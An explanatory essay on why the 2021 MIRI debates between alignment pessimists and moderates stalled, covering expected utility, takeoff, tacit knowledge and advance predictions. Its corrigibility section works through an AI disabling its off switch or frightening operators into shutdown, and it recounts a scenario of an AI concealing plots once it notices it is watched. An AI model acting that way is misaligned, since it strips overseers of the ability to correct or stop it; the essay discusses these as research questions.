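# Why structured debates between alignment pessimists and moderates tended to stall

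## The debates, the two sides and what counts as stalling

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Alignment researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because such a system with the wrong goals could become more powerful than the people trying to correct it. They have disagreed for years about how hard the problem is. Between September and November 2021, some of the best-known people in the field argued about it in a series of long written chats. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, hosted the chats and published them almost unedited. Everyone involved took the danger seriously and argued in good faith, but most of the main disagreements remained unresolved. People have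 since blamed one side's failure to convey its background knowledge, theories that yielded no checkable predictions, clashing standards of evidence, and the chat format.

### The two sides

The pessimists expect alignment to fail by default and see little hope in current research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares did most of the talking for this side. The moderates think alignment may well be solved. Their main speakers were Richard Ngo (by then at OpenAI), Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center) and Rohin Shah (DeepMind), with affiliations as listed in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. They are moderate only by the standards of this argument. In the closing discussion of that series, Christiano said that alignment schemes that fail to scale probably break down once an AI can outsmart its overseers, and that the most likely result is then a universe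 with no connection to anything humans directly care about.

Yudkowsky set out the pessimists' case in his first discussion with Ngo. He argued that after AGI becomes possible, there will be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups have it. Somebody has to use that time to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world, and an AI strong enough to do that is also strong enough to kill everyone if its goals are slightly off. The work has to succeed on the first serious try. Yudkowsky supposed that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple methods that work, but he complained that nobody has that textbook and that the field, in the words of MIRI's summary, has made "almost no progress". When Ngo later pressed him for the probability of being saved by what Yudkowsky called a miracle, he answered less than 10 percent. Yudkowsky and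 Soares did not soften their position afterwards. MIRI announced their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for September 2025.

The moderates had less of a shared position. Ngo didn't claim to have a particular solution. He was very uncertain about how hard the problem would be, and thought the evidence of the previous decade had made it look easier. GPT-3, a text-generating model OpenAI released in 2020, could do a fair number of reasoning tasks without seeming to have goals, so AIs might become very good at research, including alignment research, before they became the kind of system that takes over the world.

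Shah set out a more itemised case in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last of the logs. Shah argued that many partial measures don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal, and that this may be enough. Shah also gave a "non-trivial" probability to an AI's goals turning out good enough to avoid catastrophe without much alignment effort, and expected at least some coordination to avoid the riskiest systems. In the closing discussion, which Bensinger posted as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Shah described the hoped-for outcome: a method of aligning AI that costs little compared with building it, near-universal use of that method, and regulation to deal with the few who don't use it.

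### The ideas they argued over

Much of the argument was about *consequentialism*, which in these debates means choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, whether or not the agent thinks of it that way, and not the ethical doctrine. Yudkowsky gave the example of a person who gets food in two very different environments. Something inside the person must, in effect, be searching for movements that end in food, and a cat chasing a mouse does a simpler version of this. He held that the danger comes from the strength of the search, whatever machinery carries it out, so an AI that only writes plans for humans is hardly safer than one that acts. Ngo doubted that the concept, even if true in the extreme case, was much help in understanding the AIs that would come first.

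It rests on *expected utility theory*, the theory that a coherent agent weighs each possible outcome by its value and its probability. For each action *a*, the agent adds up P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*) over the possible outcomes *o*, where P is probability and U is how much the agent values the outcome. It then picks the action with the highest total. The usual argument for the theory is the money pump. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, hold the same fruit and be three pennies poorer. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's session of 14 September, Yudkowsky interpreted the theory broadly, arguing that anything that gives different futures different weights in its planning is doing a version of it, even if it never uses numbers.

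A *pivotal act* is an action, probably requiring AGI, that prevents any later AGI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky's stock example was building microscopic self-replicating machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He said he had a different act in mind, but that this one roughly matched it in power and in how far it fell outside acceptable politics. Ngo proposed a milder candidate, using AI to make faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than the GPU-melting machines because it would mean letting an AI write AI code and model human psychology in detail.

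*Takeoff* is the transition from AI roughly as it was in 2021 to AI that transforms the world. Christiano expected it to be gradual, which his 2018 article "Takeoff Speeds" defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. In Yudkowsky's *mainline*, the single course of events he most expected, growth stays near 5 percent a year until everyone dies within seconds. At that rate, output doubles in about 14 years. When the two discussed the article, Yudkowsky granted that every powerful technology has forerunners, but he objected that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but haven't built spaceships.

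This matters for alignment because a gradual takeoff, unlike a sudden one, would give researchers years to learn from powerful but survivable systems.

### How the conversations ran

Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September 2021, on the group-chat service Discord, with Soares moderating. They typed for about 90 minutes, broke for half an hour, and did it again. Other researchers could watch and comment during the breaks. Between sessions Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in shared documents, where the people summarised could object line by line. Over the following weeks the circle widened to include, among others, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. MIRI's index of the logs gives this order of events:

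| Dates (2021) | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Difficulty of alignment; pivotal acts |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether "consequentialism" helps to predict advanced AI |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Gradual or sudden takeoff |
| 18–20 September | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AGI would think; Soares's attempt to sharpen Ngo's critique |
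| 20–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Shulman, Yudkowsky | AI progress and what each view predicts |
| 23 September – 2 October | Open to all | How to forecast technology |
| 25 September | Ngo, with replies | Ngo's own case for optimism |
| 4 October | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Shallow and deep cognition |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; human evolution |
| 6–14 November | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might generalise less well than capabilities |

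Yudkowsky spoke in every two-person exchange. The record is therefore mostly of one pessimist, with help from Soares, arguing with a series of moderates, rather than of two camps debating. This makes it hard to separate what is peculiar to Yudkowsky's way of arguing from pessimism in general.

Bensinger, a MIRI colleague, lightly edited the logs for publication. The editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, added links and paragraph breaks, and moved some messages so that replies followed what they answered. The only substance they removed was the names of people who preferred not to be cited. Publication began in November 2021. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced that the last logs were out, and on 2 March the main participants took questions on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community writes. According to the announcement, *AI views and disagreements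 AMA*, they spoke for themselves and not for their employers.

The result runs to 198,846 words by LessWrong's count, or about thirteen hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Peter Wildeford, who reported the count in the discussion that Bensinger opened, asked whether anybody planned to invest in summaries.

### What a debate could achieve

Yudkowsky opened the first session by saying that the difficulty of alignment "ought to be resolved somehow, which we can hopefully fully do today". That would have been convergence, meaning that the two sides' answers to the main question moved close together. They did not converge that day or later. In the closing discussion that Bensinger opened, Shah still thought the disagreement with Yudkowsky was mostly about the "mechanisms underlying intelligence".

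Smaller changes of view are harder to judge, partly because people can discover that they disagreed less than they thought. After Yudkowsky said "less than 10 percent" on 14 September, Ngo became "significantly less confident" about how much the two differed on AI cognition. Yudkowsky replied that a gap remained, because his model ruled out something that was possible under Ngo's.

Even without converging, the two sides could have agreed on what would settle the matter. A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change someone's mind about the main question. It is most useful when both people share it, because otherwise settling it changes only one person's mind. Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to a shared crux early on. Ngo said it was a crux for him whether using AI for alignment research requires dangerous abilities. But when Soares proposed a more general version, that any system able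 to carry out a pivotal act would by default be steering the future, Ngo accepted it as a crux for alignment research and maybe for some other pivotal acts, but not for all, and not necessarily for most. Shah, summarising the exchange two months later, still wished they had spent longer on whether limited AI could do alignment research.

A test requires more than a crux does, because both sides have to agree in advance that some observation would count for one of them and against the other. Christiano's four-year doubling meets that requirement, but its timing makes it nearly useless, since on Yudkowsky's account nobody would be alive to check the result.

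A debate has *stalled* when it ends without the two sides converging on the main question or agreeing on a test that could settle it. A stalled debate may still have been worth having. On 14 September, Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models rather than press claims of his own, and would prefer to continue doing so. Someone with that aim succeeds when they can state the other side's view in terms its holder accepts, even if they think it is false.

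In the running summary, Ngo first wrote that Yudkowsky thought alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to lying down and dying. Ngo changed the phrase to "very far from adequate", then added "on our current trajectory" after Yudkowsky objected to the unconditional "will". Yudkowsky accepted that version. Shah had more trouble with a newsletter summary in November. Yudkowsky refused to have any argument called his "main" one. He said he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have answered someone else differently. He also rejected one of Shah's sentences because it divided up the problem in a way he never would.

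The pessimists made fewer attempts to summarise the moderates' views. When asked in the first session to summarise Ngo's position, Yudkowsky doubted that he could do it in a "non-straw way", meaning without caricaturing it. Later that month, Soares tried to state Ngo's critique more sharply than Ngo had.

A debate that leaves its participants' views unchanged can still change what readers think or work on, and publishing the logs only makes sense if that counts. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote a proposal for building AI that accepts correction, partly in response to the first Ngo–Yudkowsky discussion, then brought it to the closing thread and asked whether anyone could show that it was doomed. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, another reader's entry for a competition at the University of California, Berkeley, draws on the forecasting sessions and divides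 the sides in the takeoff dispute into "gradualists" such as Christiano and "catastrophists" such as Yudkowsky. The blogger Scott Alexander went back to Yudkowsky with a list of questions, and in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* the two discussed again when an AI counts as consequentialist.

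## Why pessimists blamed missing background

The pessimists thought the debates stalled because their listeners lacked the background to follow the argument. Yudkowsky had held a version of this view long before the debates. His October 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, was about why experts have so much trouble explaining themselves. *Inferential distance* is the number of intermediate ideas a listener must acquire before a speaker's argument makes sense. Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate it because they evolved in bands of at most 200, without writing, where everybody shared the same general knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. He argued that in such a band, anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot.

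Yudkowsky thought people still react this way to subjects with much longer chains of reasoning. In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist raised on the history of science from Newton to Einstein finds this a powerful argument, but someone without that background finds it only mildly interesting. That listener decides that the biologist is arrogant, and the biologist decides that the listener is a fool. Explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. Yudkowsky advised them to start from what the audience already accepts and build every step from there. He also warned speakers never to hint that they were a dozen steps ahead or had special knowledge, because the audience would find them condescending.

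The evolutionary part is speculation, and Yudkowsky offered no measurements to support it, but the practical advice doesn't depend on that part. In 2021 he went against his own warning.

### The homework

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's session of 14 September, Ngo asked what a utility function assigns values to, using a human as the example. Yudkowsky replied that to understand the concept as he did, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He suggested that the exercises might involve showing Ngo an agent whose choices supposedly could not fit expected utility theory, and having him work out how to pump money out of it or find money that it would pass up, "a few dozen times". Yudkowsky wondered whether telling Ngo this helped. He said that if someone told him the same thing, he would guess how the homework was going to change his mind and make that change immediately.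 He thought many other people lacked that habit.

This goes further than the 2007 essay. A speaker can cover a long inferential distance with enough words, and Yudkowsky had already written many in the Sequences, his long series of blog essays on reasoning. Ngo said he was familiar with the relevant essays. If the concept comes only with practice, no amount of explanation could have conveyed it.

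### A money pump, worked through

The fruit trader who pays a penny for every swap has circular preferences. Most people's inconsistencies are less obvious and involve probability. The following exercise, of the kind Yudkowsky described, is adapted from a puzzle the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953.

Ana can have $1,000 for certain or a 90 percent chance of $1,200. She takes the certain $1,000. On another day she can have a 50 percent chance of $1,000 or a 45 percent chance of $1,200. The two chances feel about the same to her, so she goes for the larger prize. Plenty of people choose this way, but no set of values can justify both choices. If getting nothing has a value of 0, the first choice means that

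U($1,000) > 0.9 × U($1,200).

The second means that 0.45 × U($1,200) > 0.5 × U($1,000). Doubling both sides gives

0.9 × U($1,200) > U($1,000),

which contradicts the first.

A trader can take Ana's money by first giving her a ticket that pays $1,000 if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, the trader offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 90 percent chance of $1,200 if the coin lands heads. Ana prefers a 45 percent chance of $1,200 to a 50 percent chance of $1,000, so she pays a dollar to switch. If the coin lands tails, both tickets are worthless and she has lost the dollar. If it lands heads, she prefers a certain $1,000 to a 90 percent chance of $1,200, so she pays another dollar to switch back and ends up with her original ticket, two dollars poorer. She loses an average of $1.50 a round, or about $60 over 40 rounds.

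Part of the exercise is to look for ways Ana could avoid the problem. She could foresee the second swap and refuse the first. She could also say that winning nothing after turning down a certain $1,000 feels much worse than winning nothing on a coin toss. The two outcomes would then have different values, and her choices would fit the theory. Ngo raised a similar case in the chat, an agent that turns down money for honour. Yudkowsky answered, in part, that an observer may be able to see honour as a way of steering towards some destination, even if the agent never thinks of it that way. Such reinterpretations are one reason the moderates kept asking what the theory predicted.

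Someone who worked through a few dozen cases like Ana's would probably get quicker at noticing the weights behind other people's choices. Yudkowsky claimed a similar skill, saying he could stare at something for a few seconds and see how to read it as "navigating paths through time", whereas others thought consequentialism happened only when a person consciously thought about consequences.

The exercise teaches less about AI. It gives a reason to think that an agent nobody can exploit will act as if it had consistent values and probabilities, but no reason to think that training will produce such an agent, or by when. It also doesn't show what the agent would want, since even a robot that only twitches is perfectly consistent if it values twitching.

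Yudkowsky connected the theory to AI by claiming that the pattern that makes a brain's behaviour coherent is simple, even though the brain is large, and that a simple pattern can carry over to new situations even where the similarities are weak. He rejected Ngo's suggestion that people still pursue goals in the modern world, for which evolution did not prepare them, only because they can reflect on their goals or because the modern world is very similar to the ancestral environment. Natural selection trained humans to run around the savanna, and they also went to the Moon. He expected an AI to acquire the same pattern if it was trained until it could solve many new problems. The example of taking Ana's money gives no practice in judging whether he was right, because his claim is about what training does to minds. Few cases support that claim, and Yudkowsky counted only two major ones, natural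 selection and humans.

### Discoveries, lineages and secrets

On 14 September, Yudkowsky described what he called an old despair. He thought the typical person in effective altruism, a charitable movement many people in the debate had ties to, had never discovered unexpected order in the world or used a generalisation that correctly covered cases where it didn't obviously apply. In his view, they had seen only fake versions of this, such as someone explaining that capitalism is responsible for everything wrong with the world. So when he called some unlikely thing an example of "navigating a path through time", they assumed he was doing the same. He could use simpler words, but he would lose some of the technical content, and he wrote that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed".

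Yudkowsky returned to the theme when he talked with Ngo again on 4 October. He worried that some of his arguments would not sink in without "some life experience with actual discoveries". Real science, he said, passes from mentor to student in "rare lineages and apprenticeships", which is why China's spending on universities and journals had produced so little of it. In November he told Shah that he might be among the last people who knew how to say anything concrete. He recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's story about a class discussing "essential objects". Feynman asked whether a brick was one, and everyone in the room turned out to have a different idea of what that would mean. Yudkowsky suspected that optimists about AGI stayed optimistic because they were similarly vague. Shah didn't accept this as a description of his own thinking, and thought stories of doom were just as vague,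 especially about how anyone would build the superintelligence and why it would turn out so badly misaligned.

Some of the missing background was secret. On 4 October Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI other than by making existing networks bigger. He would not explain them, because publishing a true theory would do the Earth a disservice and an argument based on a false one would be unsound. This reasoning is coherent, but secrecy is a different problem from a concept that takes practice to learn, and homework wouldn't solve it.

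Yudkowsky gave a more concrete source for his intuitions in the November log with Shah. They were discussing *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to carry over from safe training tasks to dangerous real ones, but he did not expect its corrigibility to. He said much of his suspicion came from MIRI's failed attempts to describe an agent that maximises expected utility and still lets people shut it down.

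A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI values finishing its job at 10 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 30 percent chance that its operators will press the off switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the AI and disabling it is worth 10, so the AI disables it. The designers might try to fix this by making the AI value shutdown at 12, but then it does best by getting itself shut down, perhaps by frightening the operators into pressing the switch. If they set the value at exactly 10, the AI has no preference either way, and if keeping the switch working takes even a little effort, it has a reason to let the switch break.

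MIRI wanted a sensible version of the theory that avoided both failures. Yudkowsky said that neither its researchers nor the outsiders who came to its workshops ever found one. Someone could be asked to study this history, and a researcher who has watched repeated repairs fail in related ways has some reason to be suspicious of the next. But Shah already knew MIRI's 2015 paper on the problem and did not find it convincing. Shah thought MIRI had tried to impose corrigibility "from the outside" on a system that already had some other goal, when it might be possible to build a system whose goal was itself corrigible.

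### Skills that nobody can write down

Sociologists of science use the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. Yudkowsky's claim to have some is not outlandish. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins documented a well-known case among physicists. A Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 that it had a gas laser working at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half that pressure. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build one of these TEA lasers. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five laboratories in North America.

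Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins twice heard of people who had failed after trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Yet anybody who had already built the simpler type could make another in a few days.

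Deliberate secrecy explains part of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. But laboratories that were trying to help also failed, because they didn't know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

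Collins argued that all knowledge, even algebra, is partly tacit, though he conceded that this is unusually easy to see in a new experimental field. If he was right, Yudkowsky's talk of apprenticeship makes sense, and several hours of typed debate were a poor substitute for an apprenticeship.

One weakness of the comparison is that Collins and the physicists could tell who had the skill by whether the laser worked, whereas in 2021 nobody had a comparable way to tell who was good at foreseeing the behaviour of an AI smarter than its makers. The banister rail example is also a problem for the pessimists, because people with a working laser were wrong about which features made it work. Yudkowsky could likewise have a real insight into goal-directed minds and still be wrong about which part of it was essential. For instance, he might be insisting on expected utility theory where something looser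 would do.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Even without a working laser to point to, a listener can ask whether the speaker has had any chance to acquire the skill. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took up this question in 2009. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment fails, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition serves them well, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they argued that skilled intuition develops only where the environment offers reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses, fire commanders and chess masters can meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein cited a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts did no better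 at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Confidence is a poor guide, because an unfounded intuition can feel just like a sound one. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Yudkowsky gave a similar account of scientific insight on 4 October. He said that when scientists rely on pure intuition, that intuition has been "trained by past success and failure". His own training seems to have been uneven. Someone who proposes a utility function for a corrigible agent can often learn quickly that it fails, as with the values of 0, 12 and 10 in the shutdown example. MIRI's researchers did a lot of this work, so it is reasonable to trust their sense that a given scheme is flawed. Kahneman and Klein observed that expertise is usually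 uneven in this way. For example, an auditor may be very good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud.

Nobody had comparable practice at judging how a superhuman AI would turn out, because there had never been one. That question looks more like Tetlock's long-range forecasts than like the nurses' diagnoses. The moderates had no better record behind their hopes for a gradual and correctable transition. Ngo mostly claimed to be uncertain, though, which needs less support than a confident prediction.

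Yudkowsky gave a partial answer on 14 September. He pointed out that political superforecasters keep making well-calibrated predictions about very murky matters, often without any clearly stated theory. But they earn the title by answering many questions whose outcomes become known, and no such practice was available for AGI.

The pessimists' stronger reply was that waiting for feedback could kill everyone. Shah asked why developers could not label an AI's good and bad outputs and train it on the labels. Yudkowsky answered that the first output from a superintelligent system would be lethal, so "there is nobody left to label the data".

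He also expected feedback from weaker systems to mislead operators. In the follow-up comments by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, he described an AI that at first plots openly against its operators. When it works out that they are watching, the plots disappear, and the operators credit their latest round of safety training. More careful operators would keep trying fixes on systems weak enough to observe and check each fix on a somewhat smarter system. Eventually one would pass that check but fail on a system able to kill them.

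Kahneman and Klein called such settings *wicked* environments, a term they took from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Their example is a physician of the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease to the patients he suspected and his predictions came true.

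If alignment is wicked in this sense, the pessimists are right that experience with weak systems could produce false confidence. But then nobody, including the pessimists, can have learned good intuitions about it from experience. They could answer that they relied on theory, not intuition. In that case other people should be able to examine the theory, and Ngo complained that he couldn't.

### How it looked to the listener

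Ngo made the complaint in a public comment that Bensinger later copied into the Shah and Yudkowsky log. "You have the abstraction in your head, and I don't," he wrote. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from the theory of consequentialism, Ngo was in much the same position as if the investor George Soros had told him that something followed from reflexivity, Soros's theory of how beliefs and markets influence each other. Ngo needed a way to tell whether the speaker had a precise concept or just a suggestive metaphor. A full explanation would have been the most reliable way, but Yudkowsky found that so difficult that Ngo asked for impressive predictions instead.

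Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He compared it to asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful by producing some valuable object, when the sensible question was how anyone knew that the planets fitted the mathematics. He said a proper explanation would take a series of essays that he didn't have time to write. Ngo replied that the rules for applying calculus to planets are so clear that they leave little room for confusion. He placed evolution about halfway between mathematics and an ordinary empirical theory, and noted how easily people go wrong when they apply it to culture. Yudkowsky had also suggested that Ngo was following standards he had been raised to revere, and Ngo asked him to "assume I'm at least making a more interesting error than that". The 2007 essay had predicted this sort of reaction.

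Ngo was right that when a speaker can't explain a claim, the listener can't tell whether it is an insight or a mistake. But people can sometimes verify tacit knowledge later. Kahneman and Klein described nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't tell researchers how they did it. The researchers went through specific past cases with them and drew out a range of cues, including several that no published work on nursing or medicine had described. A few of the cues were the reverse of what doctors look for in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training course. Similarly, other chess grandmasters could not see everything that Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov saw, but they recognised that an idea was good once someone led them through it.

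The nearest equivalent to those case histories was MIRI's record of failed attempts at the shutdown problem, which took up only a few messages in the conversation with Shah. An interviewer using the nurses' method would have asked which schemes MIRI tried, in what order, and how each one failed. The answers might have conveyed more of Yudkowsky's intuition than the abstract discussion did, and they would have given outsiders something to check.

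Listeners had nothing to check, so they had to decide how far to trust Yudkowsky personally. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addressed this question and drew a long discussion. Its author later said that, in a rewrite, the general conclusion about deferring to Yudkowsky would need either a fuller defence or removal.

### Whether more background changed minds

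If missing background kept the two sides apart, moderates who gained more background should have become more pessimistic. The logs contain a few small tests of this, with mixed results.

On 4 October Yudkowsky claimed that learning almost any specifics about how general intelligence works would predictably move people away from using the human brain to estimate how much computing power an AGI needs. This confused Ngo, because learning the details of a related question had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. He had once found it fairly compelling that since humans pulled ahead of other species very fast by evolution's standards, AIs would pull ahead fast too. After looking into it, he concluded that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap, and that nothing similar would happen when people train AIs. Later in the same session, they discussed what inventing a science of nanotechnology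 would take, and Ngo said this made Yudkowsky's position "feel more compelling", though he wasn't sure how much of the effect came from a general sense that intelligence is magic.

Some of the inferential distance was real even between specialists. About two hours into their live exchange on 6 November, Shah and Yudkowsky discovered that they had been using "corrigibility" in different senses. Shah had worked at a Berkeley research centre where people treated MIRI's and Christiano's versions as separate concepts. By the next morning, he had decided that everyone had meant the same thing all along. Soares read Shah's descriptions and was still not confident "that communication has occurred". If two specialists took that long to notice they were using a central term differently, misunderstandings probably explain some of the other disagreements too.

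But Shah accepted much of what the pessimists thought their listeners were missing. In the draft newsletter, Shah expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will eventually build AIs that produce such plans. Shah's reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky concerned later steps in the argument.

The pessimists' case would be stronger if other people had reached their conclusion independently, but there is little evidence of that in the logs. Only Yudkowsky and Soares argued at length that catastrophe was the likely outcome, and since they were colleagues at MIRI, their agreement adds little to what either of them says alone. The workshop visitors who failed to solve the shutdown problem were somewhat more independent, but their failure suggests only that a utility function for a corrigible agent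 is hard to write down, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will kill everyone.

Ngo provided the most direct test on 7 November, when he argued on Yudkowsky's side against Shah. Shah had been defending a design in which the AI treats what humans want as unknown and learns about it from their behaviour. Shah said such an AI would ask useful questions and act cautiously while it was unsure what was good. Ngo replaced "goodness" with "winningness" and showed that the same description fitted AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar sends out scouts to learn more about winningness and plays conservatively until it does. So nothing in Shah's description showed that the design was aiming at goodness. Yudkowsky marked the message with a "+1". Ngo had found a simple structure where it wasn't obvious, the skill Yudkowsky had said his listeners lacked. He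 did this only six weeks after setting out his own case for optimism.

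## Why moderates blamed missing predictions

The moderates thought the debates stalled because the pessimists were drawing confident conclusions from a theory with no record of successful predictions, so outsiders could not judge how far to trust it. Ngo pressed this point hardest, in a discussion on 14 September 2021 that he meant as a quick clarification but that took most of an hour. He wanted *advance predictions*, which are derived from a theory before anyone knows the outcome, but Yudkowsky mostly offered *retrodictions*, which use a theory to explain facts already known.

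### An earlier theory and a surprise

Ngo began that day's session with Yudkowsky by discussing recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to make the next. Yudkowsky had emphasized this idea when he argued with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. AI had since advanced a long way without it, largely because companies trained bigger networks on more hardware. Ngo concluded that even powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world, and usually matter less as a result. He suspected that the same would happen to consequentialism.

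Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake but described it differently. He said his theory was about what happens once an AI is capable enough, and nothing had refuted that, but he had overlooked a more boring way for AI to get far before that point. He compared this to a company that worries about scaling its app to a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app, even though its ideas about scaling may have been good. Ngo replied that an argument from consequentialism to extinction therefore needs the extra premise that nothing else will make the theory much less relevant, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

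That was a significant concession, because a true theory can still be a poor guide to what happens first. A record of forecasts is one of the few ways to find out whether someone can predict what will happen first.

### The exchange

Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky said that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, since evolution had never trained humans to reach the Moon. He thought people who connected utility mainly with economics understood it far too narrowly. Ngo replied that he was asking what people had successfully predicted with the theory, rather than for evidence in general.

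Yudkowsky answered that this doesn't happen often, because people already knew most of the theory's implications from common sense. He made up a conversation in which an evolutionary psychologist predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic called Simplicio objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates. The psychologist says she meant orgasms, and Simplicio replies that those don't count because he already knew about them. Yudkowsky thought Simplicio was failing to imagine the alternatives. If evolution had not shaped our minds, organisms might just as well want things associated with rolling down hills.

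Ngo agreed that the theory of evolution mostly predicts things people already know. But it is also powerful enough that people have derived new predictions from it, and he thought they should be able to do the same with expected utility theory if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed.

Yudkowsky then offered one advance prediction, about how a large neural network will make decisions once training has taught it to solve many new problems. Ngo repeated that he wanted predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky gave everyday examples, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops somebody from making money, that person will look for a way around it. He said his forecasts of catastrophe came from nothing more exotic than this. Ngo objected that any theory can claim to cover both familiar facts and unverifiable ones. Yudkowsky replied that this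 is true only when a fallible person derives the predictions invalidly. Ngo said they were disputing exactly that, whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions validly.

Ngo said that people who find an elegant theory that fits the data they already have tend to overestimate how much that data supports it. He thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said he had addressed this in the Sequences, because people use the lack of a good enough advance prediction as an excuse to reject evolutionary psychology and some very predictable dangers of AGI. He asked what Ngo thought the theory should predict if it were true. Ngo didn't name anything specific. He said deep theories tend to shed light "in all sorts of unexpected places", and that he was unsure whether this one was deep or shallow.

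Yudkowsky said that people had only natural selection and humans to learn from, so they could either reason carefully about those two examples or profess great modesty while relying on other theories they hadn't stated. Ngo argued that if there were only two examples, it was a serious omission that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about either of them.

They then argued about what kind of theory it was. Yudkowsky asked whether addition and probability were deep theories too, and when Ngo said they were and had led to novel predictions, he asked for one that came from probability. Ngo offered most applications of the *central limit theorem*, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. For example, it implies that 100 tosses of a fair coin will give between 40 and 60 heads about 96 percent of the time. Yudkowsky replied that he could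 then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a novel prediction, such as the rules for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this would be an easy but invalid way to win, and not very relevant to whether an AGI would contain such structures. Ngo found these examples better than nothing, but thought they reflected shallower properties of the theory.

Neither example does much to settle the two men's disagreement, which was about whether trained AIs will satisfy the assumptions of expected utility theory. The central limit theorem is mathematics, so no set of coin tosses could refute it. A surprising number of heads would only show that the coins were unfair or the tosses were not independent. Observations can't refute expected utility theory either, as long as it remains mathematics.

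Yudkowsky also denied claiming the certainty of physics. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would just tell people that they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has no tested theory of forests but still tries to work out which way is north. Ngo answered that he didn't think they were as lost as Yudkowsky did, so it mattered whether the theory implying they were lost had weaknesses. Soares suspected that they disagreed more deeply about which conclusions a given set of observations permits, and both sides soon agreed to move on.

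### What a familiar fact can show

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, makes the dispute clearer. For a theory and one rival, it says

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(fact given theory) ÷ P(fact given rival).

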